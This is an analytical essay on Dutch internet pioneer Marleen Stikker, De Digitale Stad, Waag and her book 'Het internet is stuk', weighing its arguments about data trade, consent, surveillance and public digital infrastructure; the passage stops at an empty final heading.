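# Marleen Stikker and "Het internet is stuk": public values from the early internet to AI

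## Stikker's work before the book, 1993 to 2018

Marleen Stikker, born in Groningen in 1962, is a Dutch internet pioneer. In 1993 she initiated De Digitale Stad (the Digital City), an online community that gave the Dutch public free access to the internet from January 1994, and she became its "mayor". At the end of 1994 she and Caroline Nevejan founded the Amsterdam institute for technology and society now called Waag Futurelab (Waag). In *Het internet is stuk* (The internet is broken), Stikker (2019) looked back on those years and argued that companies and governments have since taken away the internet's public character, and that people can win it back.

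Stikker is still managing director of Waag, according to its website. Pakhuis de Zwijger, an Amsterdam debating centre, also described her as director in its announcement of an evening about her life and work on 20 October 2026. According to the announcement, she is the daughter of an artist-scientist and a translator, and dropped out of philosophy at the University of Amsterdam because she wanted to change the world as well as philosophise about it.

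### The ideas she starts from

Stikker's first premise is that technology is not neutral. People's cultural and political values end up in the technology they design, so it matters who designs it. She applies this to privacy. Users lose their privacy, she writes, because companies considered only shareholders' interests and chose to abuse users' trust, not because of anything inherent in the internet. She contrasts those interests with public values such as privacy, openness, democratic control and equal access.

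She also calls the early internet a commons, a resource that its users maintain and govern together and that neither a company nor the state alone owns. Much of her argument depends on this historical claim, because if the internet once worked as a commons, surveillance is not an inherent part of the technology. This is why a third of the book covers the 1990s, although its subject is the present state of the internet.

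Stikker defines sovereignty as the power to decide for oneself without a higher authority. Citizens hand part of it to the state, as far as the legal order requires. She takes digital sovereignty to include the right to act within the law without having to account for it, to go where one likes online, to manage one's own data and not to be manipulated. She also thinks cities should have the right to decide over their own information, and countries the right to protect their democracies. She rejects the sovereignty that American gun-rights nationalists claim against the state, and holds that sovereignty as she means it can exist only within a strong democracy.

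A country that wants to protect its democracy online may want to know who is posting what, but under the same definition, the person posting has a right not to explain themselves. Stikker relies on democratic principles to balance one person's freedom against the interests of others, but does not say whose claim comes first.

### How De Digitale Stad worked

Stikker came to the internet through the war in Yugoslavia. In 1991 she worked at De Balie, another Amsterdam debating centre, and helped to set up Press Now, which supported independent media in Yugoslavia as the country broke apart. Telephone calls to Zagreb and Belgrade hardly got through, and the internet was the only way to reach people there. Users at the time saw just a black screen with a blinking cursor. In 1993 Hack-Tic, a group of hackers around a magazine of that name, sold internet access for 25 guilders a month, which covered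 fifteen hours of dialling in. It had about five hundred customers, all of whom had learned the commands of the Unix operating system.

In August 1993 Stikker went to a hackers' camp near Lelystad to look for partners to help her build something easier, and chose Hack-Tic. Her model was the Free-Nets, local community networks in the United States and Canada, though she found them dull and too full of static government information. The planning group grew to thirteen people. They chose the metaphor of a city over "cyberspace" and "electronic highway" because people would feel at home in it and could play with it. The city of Amsterdam and two ministries paid for a ten-week trial, which Stikker had pitched to them by tying it to the municipal elections of March 1994.

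De Digitale Stad opened on 15 January 1994. Users dialled in by modem on one of twenty telephone lines and got a plain-text menu with a post office, a library, a town hall, their own house and a central station that linked to the rest of the internet. Anyone without a computer could use one of five public terminals in Amsterdam, and the one in the town hall became popular with homeless people.

Twenty phone lines were far too few. Rustema (2001) recalled in *The Rise and Fall of DDS* that on an ordinary evening at best one call in twenty got through. This University of Amsterdam thesis is the main independent history used here. Stikker counts nearly ten thousand residents within a few weeks, which is roughly consistent with the figure of 12,000 after six weeks in a history on the Dutch website inct.nl.

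Residents did much of the building. In the 1995 web version, a map showed squares arranged by theme with blocks of houses between them, and residents could open a café, add a square or put up a personal website behind their own front door. Residents who stayed away for three months could lose the door to a "squatter", but their website survived. The organisers also had to decide early how to handle abuse. After somebody posted the Nazi party anthem in a discussion group about multicultural society, an anti-racism organisation went to the police. Stikker and her colleagues held that users were responsible for what they posted and that existing law applied. They were able to track what individual callers did but decided that this would be unethical. They would cooperate with the police if shown a warrant.

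Stikker, the "mayor", shares the credit for all this with others. In *Digital City* (1995), Lovink, a member of the planning group, named De Balie and the Hack-Tic group as the founders. The re:DDS team, which later reconstructed the city, describes a fluid group of ten to fifteen people in *About the project*. Stikker calls herself initiator, co-architect and chair, and names the others at length.

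### The council's files and Villa Omval

The opening of the city council's files is the clearest example of De Digitale Stad putting a public value into practice. Amsterdam kept its administrative documents in a system that was accessible only from its internal network, and many politicians found it too complicated to use. Two civil servants, Reineke van Meerten and Bas Hoondert, gave the whole system to De Digitale Stad on disk. They were taking a risk, because there was no official data policy yet. Stikker believes this made Amsterdam the first municipality in the world with fully open data, while Pakhuis de Zwijger describes it as the first in Europe.

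In the first ten weeks people consulted the files more than nine thousand times. That is impressive for 1994, but it is less than once per registered resident, and the effect Stikker describes came from a few people with a strong reason to search. Squatters had occupied a house called Villa Omval in 1992 and used it partly to shelter refugees from the former Yugoslavia. Before a council debate on the house, they went through all the documents and found inconsistencies in years of deliberations. This astonished the councillors, who had never had such an overview themselves.

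The city still cleared the squatters from Villa Omval and demolished it, and Stikker concedes that the files at most slowed things down a little. The files changed who could know what the council had said, but in this case they did not force the council to act differently.

### Why it closed in 2001

Stikker attributes the end of De Digitale Stad mostly to money. The trial succeeded, and the city and the ministries paid for an extension. After that the project had to earn its own income, because in the 1990s there was no public funding for a non-profit digital public space. It could not raise venture capital either, since no private person owned it. It earned money by building and hosting websites for civil-society organisations. This work was plentiful (the Netherlands went from a handful of websites in 1994 to half a million in 2000), but it took attention away from making new things with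 and for the residents.

The poverty was partly deliberate. The organisers did not want to compete with XS4ALL, the internet provider that Hack-Tic had become, and on principle they registered no rights to the name and took out no patents. Stikker left in 1996 to work full-time at Waag. Her successor, Joost Flint, kept the project non-profit for some years and dissolved the foundation in 2001. The squares, houses and cafés disappeared, and a company carried on selling e-mail and web services.

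She is more self-critical about who controlled De Digitale Stad. It was a foundation, a Dutch legal form with a board and no members. Some residents wanted more say, but the organisers were busy keeping the project alive and treated the demand as a burden. In retrospect she calls that "a missed chance". She thinks an association or a cooperative with the residents as members might have worked better, and that an elected virtual mayor would have suited it.

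Stikker warns that her own experience colours her version, so it helps to compare it with Rustema's. He isn't neutral either, having used De Digitale Stad since 1994 and chaired the users' association that negotiated with the management to take it over, from February to May 2001. He dates the problems earlier than she does. De Digitale Stad became an institution in 1995, with Stikker still in charge, and his chapter on that year already has sections headed "No politics" and "No democracy". He thinks the organisers wanted to be a broadcaster more than a community, and that the closed design of the interface kept users from improving it. In his view, the users ended up as "passive paying consumers". He thinks the main achievement of De Digitale Stad was to give the public computing power, disk space and a connection, which was more modest than creating a new public sphere.

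The two accounts partly conflict on the interface. Stikker says that the code was open source and that residents made the city together. Both accounts can be true, since residents could be free to open a café in the program without being free to change the program. They disagree more seriously about the lesson. Stikker concludes that public projects of this kind need a base of public funding. Rustema doubts that an open space for information and communication can survive being turned into an institution, and points instead to the open standards of the internet. If he is right, De Digitale Stad would not have remained an open space even if a subsidy had kept it running.

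Besides these two causes, there was a simpler one. According to Heise's *Amsterdam Public Digital Culture 2000*, by 2000 free e-mail, web space and chat were available everywhere, often in better versions, and the Digital City was no longer almost the only way for ordinary Amsterdammers to get online. A membership vote would not have changed that. I think the missed chance was real only if members would have stayed to have a say in the Digital City after free access stopped being special.

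### The Californian ideology and a Dutch promise

Stikker presents a dispute about the state's role on the internet as the background to the story of one city. In 1995 the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron posted an essay called "The Californian Ideology" on Nettime, a mailing list for critics of internet culture. They described a new orthodoxy from Silicon Valley that mixed counterculture, free-market economics and distrust of the state. Its believers presented a political philosophy as if technology had proved it, which made debating other possible futures seem pointless. Barbrook and Cameron objected that this hid questions of power and exploitation, and that Europeans were already adopting the same ideas.

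The opposing text came a year later from John Perry Barlow, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital civil rights organisation. Barlow had spent four days at the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos (Stikker mistakenly writes the International Monetary Fund), listening to leaders who wanted to regulate the internet. He was also campaigning against the Communications Decency Act, an American bill against obscene material online. In his declaration of the independence of cyberspace, he told governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather."

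Barlow and Stikker use the same word for opposite purposes. They agree in part, since De Digitale Stad would not let the police look around without a warrant either. But Barlow denied that governments had any authority online, whereas Stikker thinks that people without a democratic state to protect them are at the mercy of whoever owns the technology. In her account, Barlow's view prevailed, and Barbrook and Cameron found an audience on Nettime but none among politicians.

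Stikker's contrast between a public-minded Europe and a commercial America is too simple. She writes that Silicon Valley had no notion of public space, but her own model came from North America. Rustema reports that the alliance of community networks there had 380,000 users in December 1995 and went bankrupt the next September, when a large grant fell through. This history weakens her contrast between the two continents, though it somewhat strengthens her point about money.

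The Dutch government initially expressed views similar to Stikker's. In the introduction to its national action plan for "electronic highways", published at the end of 1994, the cabinet wrote that a public domain exists beside the market and that the state has a special responsibility for it. It based this on citizens' basic rights, including freedom of information and the protection of private life. Stikker says that the government soon forgot the promise. It was privatising energy, telecommunications and public transport in the same years, and it spent its public internet funding on subsidies for companies and on its own projects. She adds that politicians forbade the public broadcasters to develop new internet services, which removed a chance to create a social media platform that didn't require people to give up their privacy.

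According to Netkwesties, a Dutch online magazine, the national plans put suppliers and the economy first and treated citizens mainly as passive users, while Amsterdam treated them as active participants. If that is right, the statements about the public domain never had much policy behind them, and there was perhaps less to forget than Stikker suggests.

### Waag's campaigns, from "free" services to Facebook

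Waag began as a second attempt to keep some public influence over the technology. Stikker and Nevejan set up a foundation in December 1994 and won a council competition for the lease of the Waag, a medieval city gate on the Nieuwmarkt where surgeons had once dissected criminals before a paying public. They liked that tradition of research in front of an audience, and brought designers, programmers, scientists and artists together to continue it with new technology. Stikker regrets that De Digitale Stad was a foundation, and Waag is still one, but it has the public funding that De Digitale Stad lacked. The Ministry of Culture and the Amsterdam arts fund both support Waag for 2025 to 2028.

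Waag's early campaigns combined politics and art. In "We Want Bandwidth", at the 1997 Documenta exhibition in Kassel, it argued that democracy requires enough network capacity for people to contribute as well as receive. The designer Mieke Gerritzen edited the slogans into photographs of the town to fake a demonstration, and a local newspaper printed one of the images.

The "Follow the Free" campaign, launched in Helsinki in 1998, was closer to the book's argument. New companies were giving away e-mail and chat to tie people to them as quickly as possible. The campaigners pointed out that "free" has two meanings in English. Free software gives its users freedom, because they can read the code and check it for hidden instructions, while a free e-mail account only costs no money, and the provider will want something else in return. The campaign came years before the trade in personal data was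 widely discussed, and it is probably the best evidence for Stikker's claim that the pioneers foresaw the problems. In 1999 Waag followed it with a text on "Public Domain 2.0", a digital space that citizens would help to shape and that neither commercial interests nor a state monopoly would dominate.

Over the next decade, Stikker combined protest with other work. In 2005 she and the entrepreneur Bas Verhart started PICNIC, a yearly event for the media and technology industries, according to the Barcelona cultural centre CCCB. She also helped develop the Fairphone, a more sustainable smartphone.

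In 2015 Stikker closed her Facebook account and marked it with a Facebook Farewell Party, which Waag held with Geert Lovink's Institute of Network Cultures in Amsterdam's municipal theatre. The party included a detox clinic for social media addicts and videos in which people in balaclavas declared war on the company. Stikker told the audience she was leaving because users could not control who saw their messages or inspect the algorithms that decided it, and because Facebook experimented on users without their consent and followed them around the rest of the web. The hall was reasonably full, but she admits that most of those present did not really want to leave Facebook and wondered whether it was that bad.

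## What the 2019 book says went wrong

Most of the audience at the Facebook Farewell Party doubted that things were so bad. The second part of *Het internet is stuk* is in effect Stikker's reply to them. She opens it with messages that Mark Zuckerberg sent a friend in 2004, when Facebook was still a network for Harvard students. He boasted of having more than 4,000 e-mails, photographs and addresses, offered to look people up, and called those who had trusted him with their data "dumb fucks". Stikker sees the messages as evidence of intent. She argues that Big Tech, by which she chiefly means Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple, chose to profile and manipulate its users, and that for years nobody tried to stop it.

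A student's boast is weak evidence of a whole industry's intentions. Stikker's description of how the data trade works and who pays for it is more persuasive.

### From a weather app to an auction

Stikker's main example is a weather app that seven million people have installed. During installation they had to say whether the company could share their location anonymously, and a million and a half agreed, some without thinking. From then on the company can tell where those users are, even when the app is closed.

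Other businesses supply the rest of the data. A walking app records how active the user is. Social media reveal their family situation and political preferences, and the phone's tilt sensor shows whether they are lying down or standing. An upmarket grocer follows smartphones through its shop with small boxes called iBeacons and can tell how long the user lingered at the meat counter. Anyone who combines all this data has enough to identify the user and pick the advertisements they are susceptible to at that moment.

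Combining data from different sources makes the promise of anonymity worthless. A location record without a name can still identify someone, because very few people share both a home address and a workplace, and each added source narrows the choice further. The promise the user accepted was roughly true of the weather app, but it stopped being true later, when the data was combined in databases they had never heard of.

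The sale then takes place through what the advertising trade calls real-time bidding. When somebody opens a web page, software automatically auctions the advertising space on it and sends bidders information about that person. Advertisers' programs calculate what the person is worth to the advertiser and bid, and the winner's advertisement appears, all within milliseconds. Stikker writes that this happens many billions of times a day, and that the information can include religion, sexual preference, politics and reading habits. She describes it as an auction of the information itself, though technically the winner pays for the chance to show an advertisement. Because bidders need the information in order to bid, hundreds of companies may receive it, although only one pays for the space.

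The example is a composite. Stikker names neither the app nor the grocer, and she doesn't follow one real person's data through the whole chain, so the example shows what is possible, not how often it happens. A later study by the Rathenau Instituut, requested by the Dutch parliament's committee on digital affairs, describes the practice more soberly. Companies collect and analyse data on what people do on websites and in apps to personalise information, products, advertisements and prices. Prices deserve more attention than the book gives them, because a user who doesn't mind targeted advertisements may still mind paying more than other customers.

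### Why clicking "I agree" is not consent

Stikker questions whether companies obtained this data lawfully, even though users agreed to the trade. She cites a calculation by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University that an average person would need 76 days a year to read the terms of all the apps they use. Because nobody has that time, people cannot foresee what their agreement will lead to. Even if a court eventually agrees with her, nobody will get back control over the data that companies already have.

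Her source list gives no publication for the 76-day figure. It probably comes from an older estimate for website privacy policies, counted in eight-hour working days. If so, "apps" is a mistake. Her argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, reading everything would take more than a week each year, and people would still click without reading.

Stikker's argument is also less radical than it sounds, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law since 2018, already requires consent to be informed and freely given. She mostly disputes that consent is informed, by showing how little people can know, but whether it is freely given is at least as doubtful. In *Het internet is een stadhuis dat zich gaandeweg tot shoppingcenter ontpopte* (The internet is a town hall that gradually turned into a shopping centre), an interview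 by De Winde and Van Speybroeck (2020), the digital culture researcher Piia Varis points out that people who stay off social media partly exclude themselves, while those who join must accept every condition. Florian Cramer, interviewed with her, adds that somebody in the creative industries who refused the leading software would soon be out of work. Shorter and clearer terms would not help such people, because they would still have to accept them.

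Stikker's best example of this is a tractor. A farmer pays John Deere 80,000 euros for one, but the company still owns the software that runs it, and the licence forbids farmers to do their own repairs. If the tractor breaks down, they have to transport it to a garage approved by the company, and they lose working time as well as money. Sensors in the machines and the soil also produce data for models that belong to the suppliers. The suppliers often provide the data platform free for the first few years and charge once the farmer depends on it.

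She calls this being locked in, and sees it also in schools with their pupil-tracking systems and municipalities with their administrative software. Many of these products are black boxes, devices or programs whose workings the user cannot inspect. The farmer may well know what the licence says, though, but he has no other tractor available on better terms.

### What she takes from Zuboff and what she adds

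Stikker bases her account of the larger pattern on the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* gave a name to business that profits from recording, predicting and steering people's behaviour. Zuboff dates its rise to the years from 2001 to 2004. Google had exclusive access to people's search histories, found that it could use them to profile people and match advertisements to them, and decided not to tell them. Its stock market launch in 2004 showed other companies how profitable this was. As a result, companies know a great deal about people, who can find out almost nothing about the companies. Zuboff thinks it is too kind to say that users of free services are the product. She compares them to the carcass that poachers leave behind after killing an elephant for its ivory.

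The dates support Stikker's claim that surveillance is not inherent in the internet, but they fit badly with her statement that technology companies intended manipulation and abuse of private data from the very beginning. In Zuboff's account, Google started as a search engine and found the business model later.

Stikker adds her own argument about sovereignty. In 2016, 326,000 adults in the Netherlands had somebody else managing their money or personal affairs under a protective measure. A judge had ruled on each case, and the courts supervise the administrators. She argues that people have now placed themselves under the administration of companies that use profiles to act in their name without their involvement, and that this happens without a judge or supervision.

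The comparison exaggerates, since Facebook cannot sign a contract for anyone, but it does show that people who lose a flat or a job because of a profile have no hearing at which to dispute it. They may never learn that the profile played a part.

She also borrows the idea of "social cooling" from the Dutch technology critic Tijmen Schep. People who know that their clicks may count against them, for instance with a landlord or at American customs, start to avoid certain searches and websites. Expecting misuse is enough to cause this harm, even if no one misuses the data.

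It is less certain how well the manipulation works. Stikker describes The Spinner, a service that promised to influence a chosen person for 49 dollars. The customer sent the target a link that placed a small tracking file on the target's phone. For three months, the target would then see planted articles meant to make them propose marriage or resign from their job. Stikker presents this as proof of how openly companies now sell manipulation, but the service's sales pitch doesn't show that it worked. Cramer told De Winde and Van Speybroeck that Amazon's personal recommendations were still abysmal after he had been a customer for perhaps twenty years.

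Stikker partly agrees with him. She quotes Zuboff's statement that the companies know everything about us, but later writes that their picture of us does not match who we are. Her case would be stronger if she kept to the second claim, because a wrong profile can still leave somebody without a house and is harder to defend than an accurate one.

### Privacy as collateral

The most ambitious part of Stikker's diagnosis concerns where the money comes from. She begins with how banks create money. When a bank grants a loan, it creates the money by entering the same amount on both sides of its balance sheet, so it doesn't need somebody's savings first. It must keep some ratio between its assets and its loans, but she thinks this restrains it very little. The loan depends on whether the bank believes the borrower's story about the future. She takes an image from the economist Yanis Varoufakis,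 in which the banker reaches through the membrane of time and brings back value that nobody has produced yet.

Technology companies describe data as gold. Uber was losing billions a year when Stikker wrote the book. According to her, banks and investors kept supporting it because they were betting that it would build a monopoly in urban transport and eventually make money from its passenger data. Once they have invested, she argues, the data have to become valuable, or nobody can pay the money back, and our freedom and our lives are the collateral. She concludes that banks have an interest in weak privacy law, and that ordinary people do too, because their pension funds own shares in the same companies.

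Investors' money explains how a company can sell below cost for years until its local competitors give up, which greed alone does not explain. Stikker's example is the Japanese firm SoftBank, whose 100-billion-dollar Vision Fund financed start-ups that followed this pattern. SoftBank also put tens of billions into Uber and the office-rental company WeWork. Such companies could afford to lose money and to hire publicists and former politicians to reduce resistance.

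Stikker's argument about money creation requires a bank that lends, but SoftBank buys shares. An investor who buys shares hands over existing money and has no right to get it back, whereas a lender has that right and asks for collateral to protect it. By her own account, 45 billion dollars of SoftBank's capital came from the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, so it was oil money. Her pages on money creation therefore do little to explain Uber, and her short passage on oil turning into data explains more. Investments can also fail, and she reports that WeWork, valued at 47 billion early in 2019, barely escaped bankruptcy that year.

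She also applies a European Commission estimate too broadly. The Commission had estimated that better access to government data, such as maps, weather statistics and mobility data, could bring the economy 140 billion euros, directly and indirectly. A few pages later, she treats this figure as the value of "European data" and as a licence for the technology industry to borrow against people's private lives. But publishing government data such as a bus timetable is different from selling passengers' browsing histories. De Digitale Stad published government files in 1994, and Stikker still defends that. Her better objection is that cities would share their mobility data with Uber while Uber kept its own.

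In the autumn of 2019 Stikker saw the fall in Uber's share price, by a quarter in a year, as a sign that the bubble was bursting. She argued that investors were paying for a dominant position and that the passengers' data were the real prize. Uber recovered and reported its first full-year operating profit for 2023, and it earns most of its income from rides and meal deliveries. This history fits the first half of her explanation better than the second. Data help a taxi platform set fares and match drivers to customers, but that is different from collecting data to sell later. The same doubt applies to her claim, made without evidence, that electric scooter companies have no interest in rental income and want only a strategic position and the data.

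### Governments that protect and expose

Stikker expects a democratic state to protect people against all this, but finds that governments use the same tools. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed how far American intelligence had penetrated phones, routers and other internet technology. In the Netherlands, a 2017 law lets the intelligence services collect data on large groups of people who are not under suspicion, if something suspicious happens around them. The services may keep this data for three years and share it with foreign agencies. The law took effect in May 2018, although voters had rejected it in a referendum.

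The Dutch police also have Catch, a facial recognition system with 2.2 million photographs of 1.3 million people, kept for twenty to eighty years. It includes people suspected of a crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Stikker cannot believe that the country has so many serious criminals, and concludes that the database must be badly polluted. A likelier explanation is that the threshold is low. Ordinary theft carries a maximum of four years under Dutch law, and the long retention period lets suspects accumulate. This is less sinister than a corrupted database, but it is still worrying that the police can keep a shoplifting suspect's photograph for decades.

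Her account of China is weaker. She describes a credit score that falls when people jaywalk, travel without a ticket or buy alcohol too often, until they lose the right to take the train. She compares the system to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching. She lists no source for the score, and specialists on China have generally described a mix of blacklists and local trials, not one national score. The passage is therefore best read as an illustration of her point about self-censorship.

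Stikker is least careful about 5G, the mobile network that telecom companies were then about to build. She says that radio radiation has been shown to harm people, animals and plants, but soon afterwards says that scientists' reports contradict each other. The only source she lists for the health claim is the website of a campaign against 5G. Her better objections are that the network would need many more masts and that the promised uses, such as remote surgery, did not seem to need it.

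Stikker criticises the EU for protecting privacy in some ways and undermining it in others. She says the GDPR has made a clear difference. Yet the EU also promoted smart electricity meters, whose readings every fifteen minutes can reveal when a household showers, cooks or goes on holiday. The European privacy supervisor warned that they could also reveal which television programmes people watch. Stikker first says that every household must have a meter before 2020 and then that people may refuse, so the obligation was weaker than she makes it sound. But members of the Dutch parliament seriously discussed prison for people who refused.

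The banking law PSD2 obliges banks to give a customer's account data to other companies if the customer agrees, on the theory that the banks' exclusive access is unfair to newcomers. Stikker objects that customers cannot judge the consequences, as with the weather app. She would have forbidden all commercial sharing of bank data, including within the bank.

Two of Stikker's principles conflict here. She defines digital sovereignty partly as the right to manage one's own data, and a customer who wants to take payment records to a cheaper service is exercising that right. A ban would protect the customer from exploitation but also make it harder to leave the bank, which is the kind of lock-in she criticises in her tractor example.

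Since the book, the EU has adopted two major laws on online platforms, both in 2022. The Digital Markets Act forbids the biggest platforms to combine personal data from their different services unless the user consents, so Stikker's objection to consent still applies. The Digital Services Act goes further in one respect, by banning platforms from using sensitive data such as religion or sexual orientation to target advertisements, even with the user's consent.

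She blames the earlier leniency partly on lobbying. In 2017 she visited Uber's Dutch office, where she refused to sign a confidentiality agreement. Her host, Bart de Liefde, had moved to Uber directly from parliament, where he had asked the minister to confirm that no Dutch city could ban Uber. After their talk he decided not to appear at a public debate with her. She lists others who made similar career moves, including a former Green member of parliament who went to Google. The list shows that the companies had good access to politicians, but not which decisions that access changed.

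### Who broke it?

In most of Part 2, Stikker blames companies that made deliberate choices, but in the introduction she spreads the blame much more widely. She recalls the slogan "You broke the Internet", which a hackers' collective used in 2013, and applies it to people who click "accept", consultants who advise companies on profiling, and officials who hand over public tasks to business. This, she writes, means all of us. *The internet is broken*, Waag's English summary of the book, likewise says that we allowed it to happen ourselves. When the University of Twente invited her to speak in November 2020, it asked whether the tech giants were the main culprits or whether people should also look critically at their own lazy and careless surfing.

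Stikker has a practical motive for sharing out the blame, since people who are jointly responsible can also jointly change course. That is a good reason to involve everyone in the repair, but it does not show that everyone did the damage, and her own chapters contain evidence that they did not. Clicking "accept" is not much of a fault if the terms are too long to read, leaving Facebook means losing touch with friends, and manufacturers glue their devices shut. She even calls people's trust understandable, because they know that inspectors take infected chicken and dangerous toys off the shelves and assume that somebody does the same for apps.

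It would be more consistent to divide the blame according to what people knew and could have refused. The consultant and the official, unlike the person checking the weather, had alternatives and were paid to consider them. This division also affects what should be done. In the interview by De Winde and Van Speybroeck, Cramer says that everyone needs a basic understanding of digital media, but that education is not enough without regulation. He would bar companies that ignore European privacy law from operating in Europe.

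## How Stikker proposes to repair the internet

Stikker holds many groups responsible for the state of the internet, and she asks just as many to help repair it. Part 3 of *Het internet is stuk* has tasks for schools, city councils, programmers, regulators and anyone with a Gmail account. She admits that her subtitle, which promises that we can repair the internet, is a little boastful, and that no single measure would repair it. Most people cannot simply leave the internet. Many need it for their work or to apply for benefits, and few can afford a phone that nobody can tap. She therefore wants to change the conditions for everybody, starting with the story people tell about technology, followed by the economy, design, education, public spending and finally the law.

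### Commons and who pays for them

Stikker wants an economy based on cooperation, and she cites the biologist Martin Nowak's work on the prisoner's dilemma in support. In her version, two suspects who both keep silent get two years each. If only one talks, that one gets a year and the other gets four, and if both talk they get three each. She concludes that it is best to assume the other will cooperate. With these numbers, though, talking is the better choice, because it takes a year off a suspect's sentence whatever the other does. Cooperation can be the better choice when the same people meet again and can punish a betrayal, and Stikker does mention Nowak's finding that a light punishment may be enough.

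The economist Elinor Ostrom's work supports Stikker better, because Ostrom studied real communities. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that villagers will overgraze shared land unless a private owner or the state controls it. Ostrom found a Swiss village that had solved the problem in 1517 with a single rule that nobody could graze more cows than they could feed through the winter from their own land. She compared many such cases and found that commons last when it is clear who belongs, the rules fit local circumstances and the people bound by the rules help to write them. Commons also need penalties, an easy way to settle disputes and recognition by the authorities.

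Stikker's main digital example is the operating system Linux, which runs more than half of the world's internet servers. Anyone may use it, companies earn money by providing services around it, and its founder, Linus Torvalds, is strict about which contributions he accepts. Unlike grass in a shared pasture, software isn't used up when people copy it, so the greater danger is that everyone will use it and nobody will pay for its upkeep. Stikker sees a similar problem in research, where companies take data from European universities and give nothing back.

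Stikker proposes a data commons, which she explains with shared bicycles. Rental firms would offer their bicycles on a common platform and receive the rent but no data about the customer. The city could use the data to study traffic and the police could officially request it, but nobody could sell it. Under Waag's rules for such a commons, whoever manages the data must be independent of those who use it, the rules for access must be public, and the people concerned must have a say. Cities could make membership a condition of a permit. Stikker believes the large rental firms only want the data. If she is right, they will not join, so a trial would test her claim.

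Stikker looks to cooperative local banks, crowdfunding, charitable foundations and social impact bonds for money. Investors in a social impact bond pay for a social programme and are repaid from the savings it produces. One Dutch bond put 1.2 million euros into finding work for former prisoners. These are small sums for rebuilding the internet. The EU's Next Generation Internet programme was larger, at 1.5 billion euros over several years.

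Public purchasing is the most practical source of funding. Stikker argues that if governments bought only open-source software, whose code other developers can read and build on, a market for it would develop and suppliers would lose their hold over buyers. She credits this policy with saving the British government 1.6 billion pounds in three years. Official British savings figures from that period also included spending controls and renegotiated contracts, so open source probably explains only part of the sum. Her argument still holds if the saving was smaller, because the state spends money on software anyway.

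### Design and law

DigiD, the login for Dutch government services, is an example of the kind of design process Stikker wants to change. She and her colleague Tom Demeyer found that web shops, makers of card readers and the tax office had all taken part in designing it, but no one had represented citizens. She prefers IRMA, an app conceived by the computer scientist Bart Jacobs, which lets people prove one fact at a time. Someone buying alcohol can show that they are over eighteen without giving their date of birth. Amsterdam and Nijmegen were introducing IRMA when she wrote. A 2024 EU law has since required member states to offer digital identity wallets that can do the same.

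Principles were less useful against a company that ignored them. Amsterdam put the Tada manifesto, which 86 companies and institutions had signed, into its coalition agreement. One of its principles is that algorithms do not have the last word. But when Airbnb failed to apply the city's limit of thirty rental days on its website, the city could only press for Airbnb's suspension from a regional business council, a step Stikker calls symbolic.

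Stikker ends with the law, under the motto "protect, regulate, ban, fine". She thinks the Netherlands has enough rules but too few people to enforce them. There was also little will to act. When she asked a hundred employees of the Dutch competition and consumer authority in 2014 whether somebody should investigate the platforms, 99 per cent thought not. She would curb the trade in personal data, much as the law forbids people to sell a kidney, and stop supporting digital business that is not climate-neutral, which might mean a halt to new data centres. She also supports Senator Elizabeth Warren's plan to separate Facebook from Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025, an American judge rejected the US government's attempt to force that separation.

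### The Public Stack

In programming, a stack is the set of components that together deliver a digital service. Stikker compares it to *spekkoek*, an Indonesian layer cake, because one bad layer spoils the whole. The Public Stack, Waag's framework for judging and designing technology, adds layers that engineers usually leave out, such as values and ownership. Many people contributed to it. Waag's *Public Stack Summit* (2018) distinguished three kinds of stack: a private stack treats the user as a consumer, a state stack as a subject and a public stack as a citizen. Stikker and research director Sander van der Waal wrote Waag Futurelab's *Research Agenda '25*, which runs to 2028. It traces the model to two European research projects, DECODE and ACROSS, and replaces the layers of the 2019 book with six "dimensions". The table compares the two versions, from the bottom layer up.

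| Layer in the 2019 book | What makers or buyers have to settle | Closest dimension in the 2025–2028 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Public values | What the technology is for, such as human rights | Assumptions |
| Governance | Who has a say, and by what procedure | Power and representation; governance |
| Business model | Whether it serves shareholders or society | Ownership |
| Natural resources and labour | Minerals, energy, waste and working conditions | Ecology |
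| Infrastructure, protocols, hardware, operating systems | Whether outsiders can inspect them | None of its own |
| Services and applications | Whether people can use them without tracking | None of its own |
| No separate layer | Whether design starts from fundamental rights | Legislation and regulation |

In 2019 Stikker named a specific technology for most technical layers. For the protocols she suggested SCION, a Swiss design that sends data along secure paths and that some Swiss financial institutions already used. For storage she suggested Solid, a system of personal data vaults by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. The newer version of the Public Stack is easier to apply to almost any technology, but a product could do well on all six dimensions and still contain a chip that nobody can inspect. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, has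 drawn on the Public Stack for its own "Democracy Stack".

Stikker is especially critical of schools, which warn pupils about the internet while buying Google's services and laptops with public money. Her rule for under-eighteens is "no drugs, no alcohol and no cloud". A secondary school that needs e-mail, shared documents and video meetings could instead choose Nextcloud, an open-source package that the German government's central IT provider uses, and run it on its own server or rent it from a local firm. Waag's *Report on European Digital Public Spaces* (2021) used video meetings as one of its two test cases for the stack.

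The school begins with values, deciding that nobody may profile its pupils and that every parent must be able to reach a teacher. According to VU Amsterdam's *Towards digital autonomy*, an account of an event with Waag in January 2026, a fifth of Amsterdammers have trouble with digital systems, and the participants concluded that people must always be able to deal with a person. The school therefore keeps its telephone line staffed. For governance, it lets pupils, parents and teachers help choose, and specifies in the contract who decides on later changes.

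On ownership, the school asks how the supplier earns its money and what would happen after a takeover. The telecom company KPN, for example, bought the internet provider XS4ALL in 1998 and two decades later wanted to end it, despite protests from 54,000 people. If the code is open, another firm could take over running the school's system. The legal check covers privacy law and which country's courts can give the supplier orders. For ecology, the school compares energy use and checks whether its old laptops will still work.

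Nextcloud would probably do better, but it would not pass every test. Stikker writes that no router, processor or USB stick can be trusted at present, so if one bad layer were enough to reject a product, the school could buy nothing. The Public Stack is more useful for comparing products than for approving them. It also offers no guidance if the better system needs an administrator the school cannot afford. Waag's agenda mentions a design method for settling conflicts between values, but does not rank them.

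### What people have built

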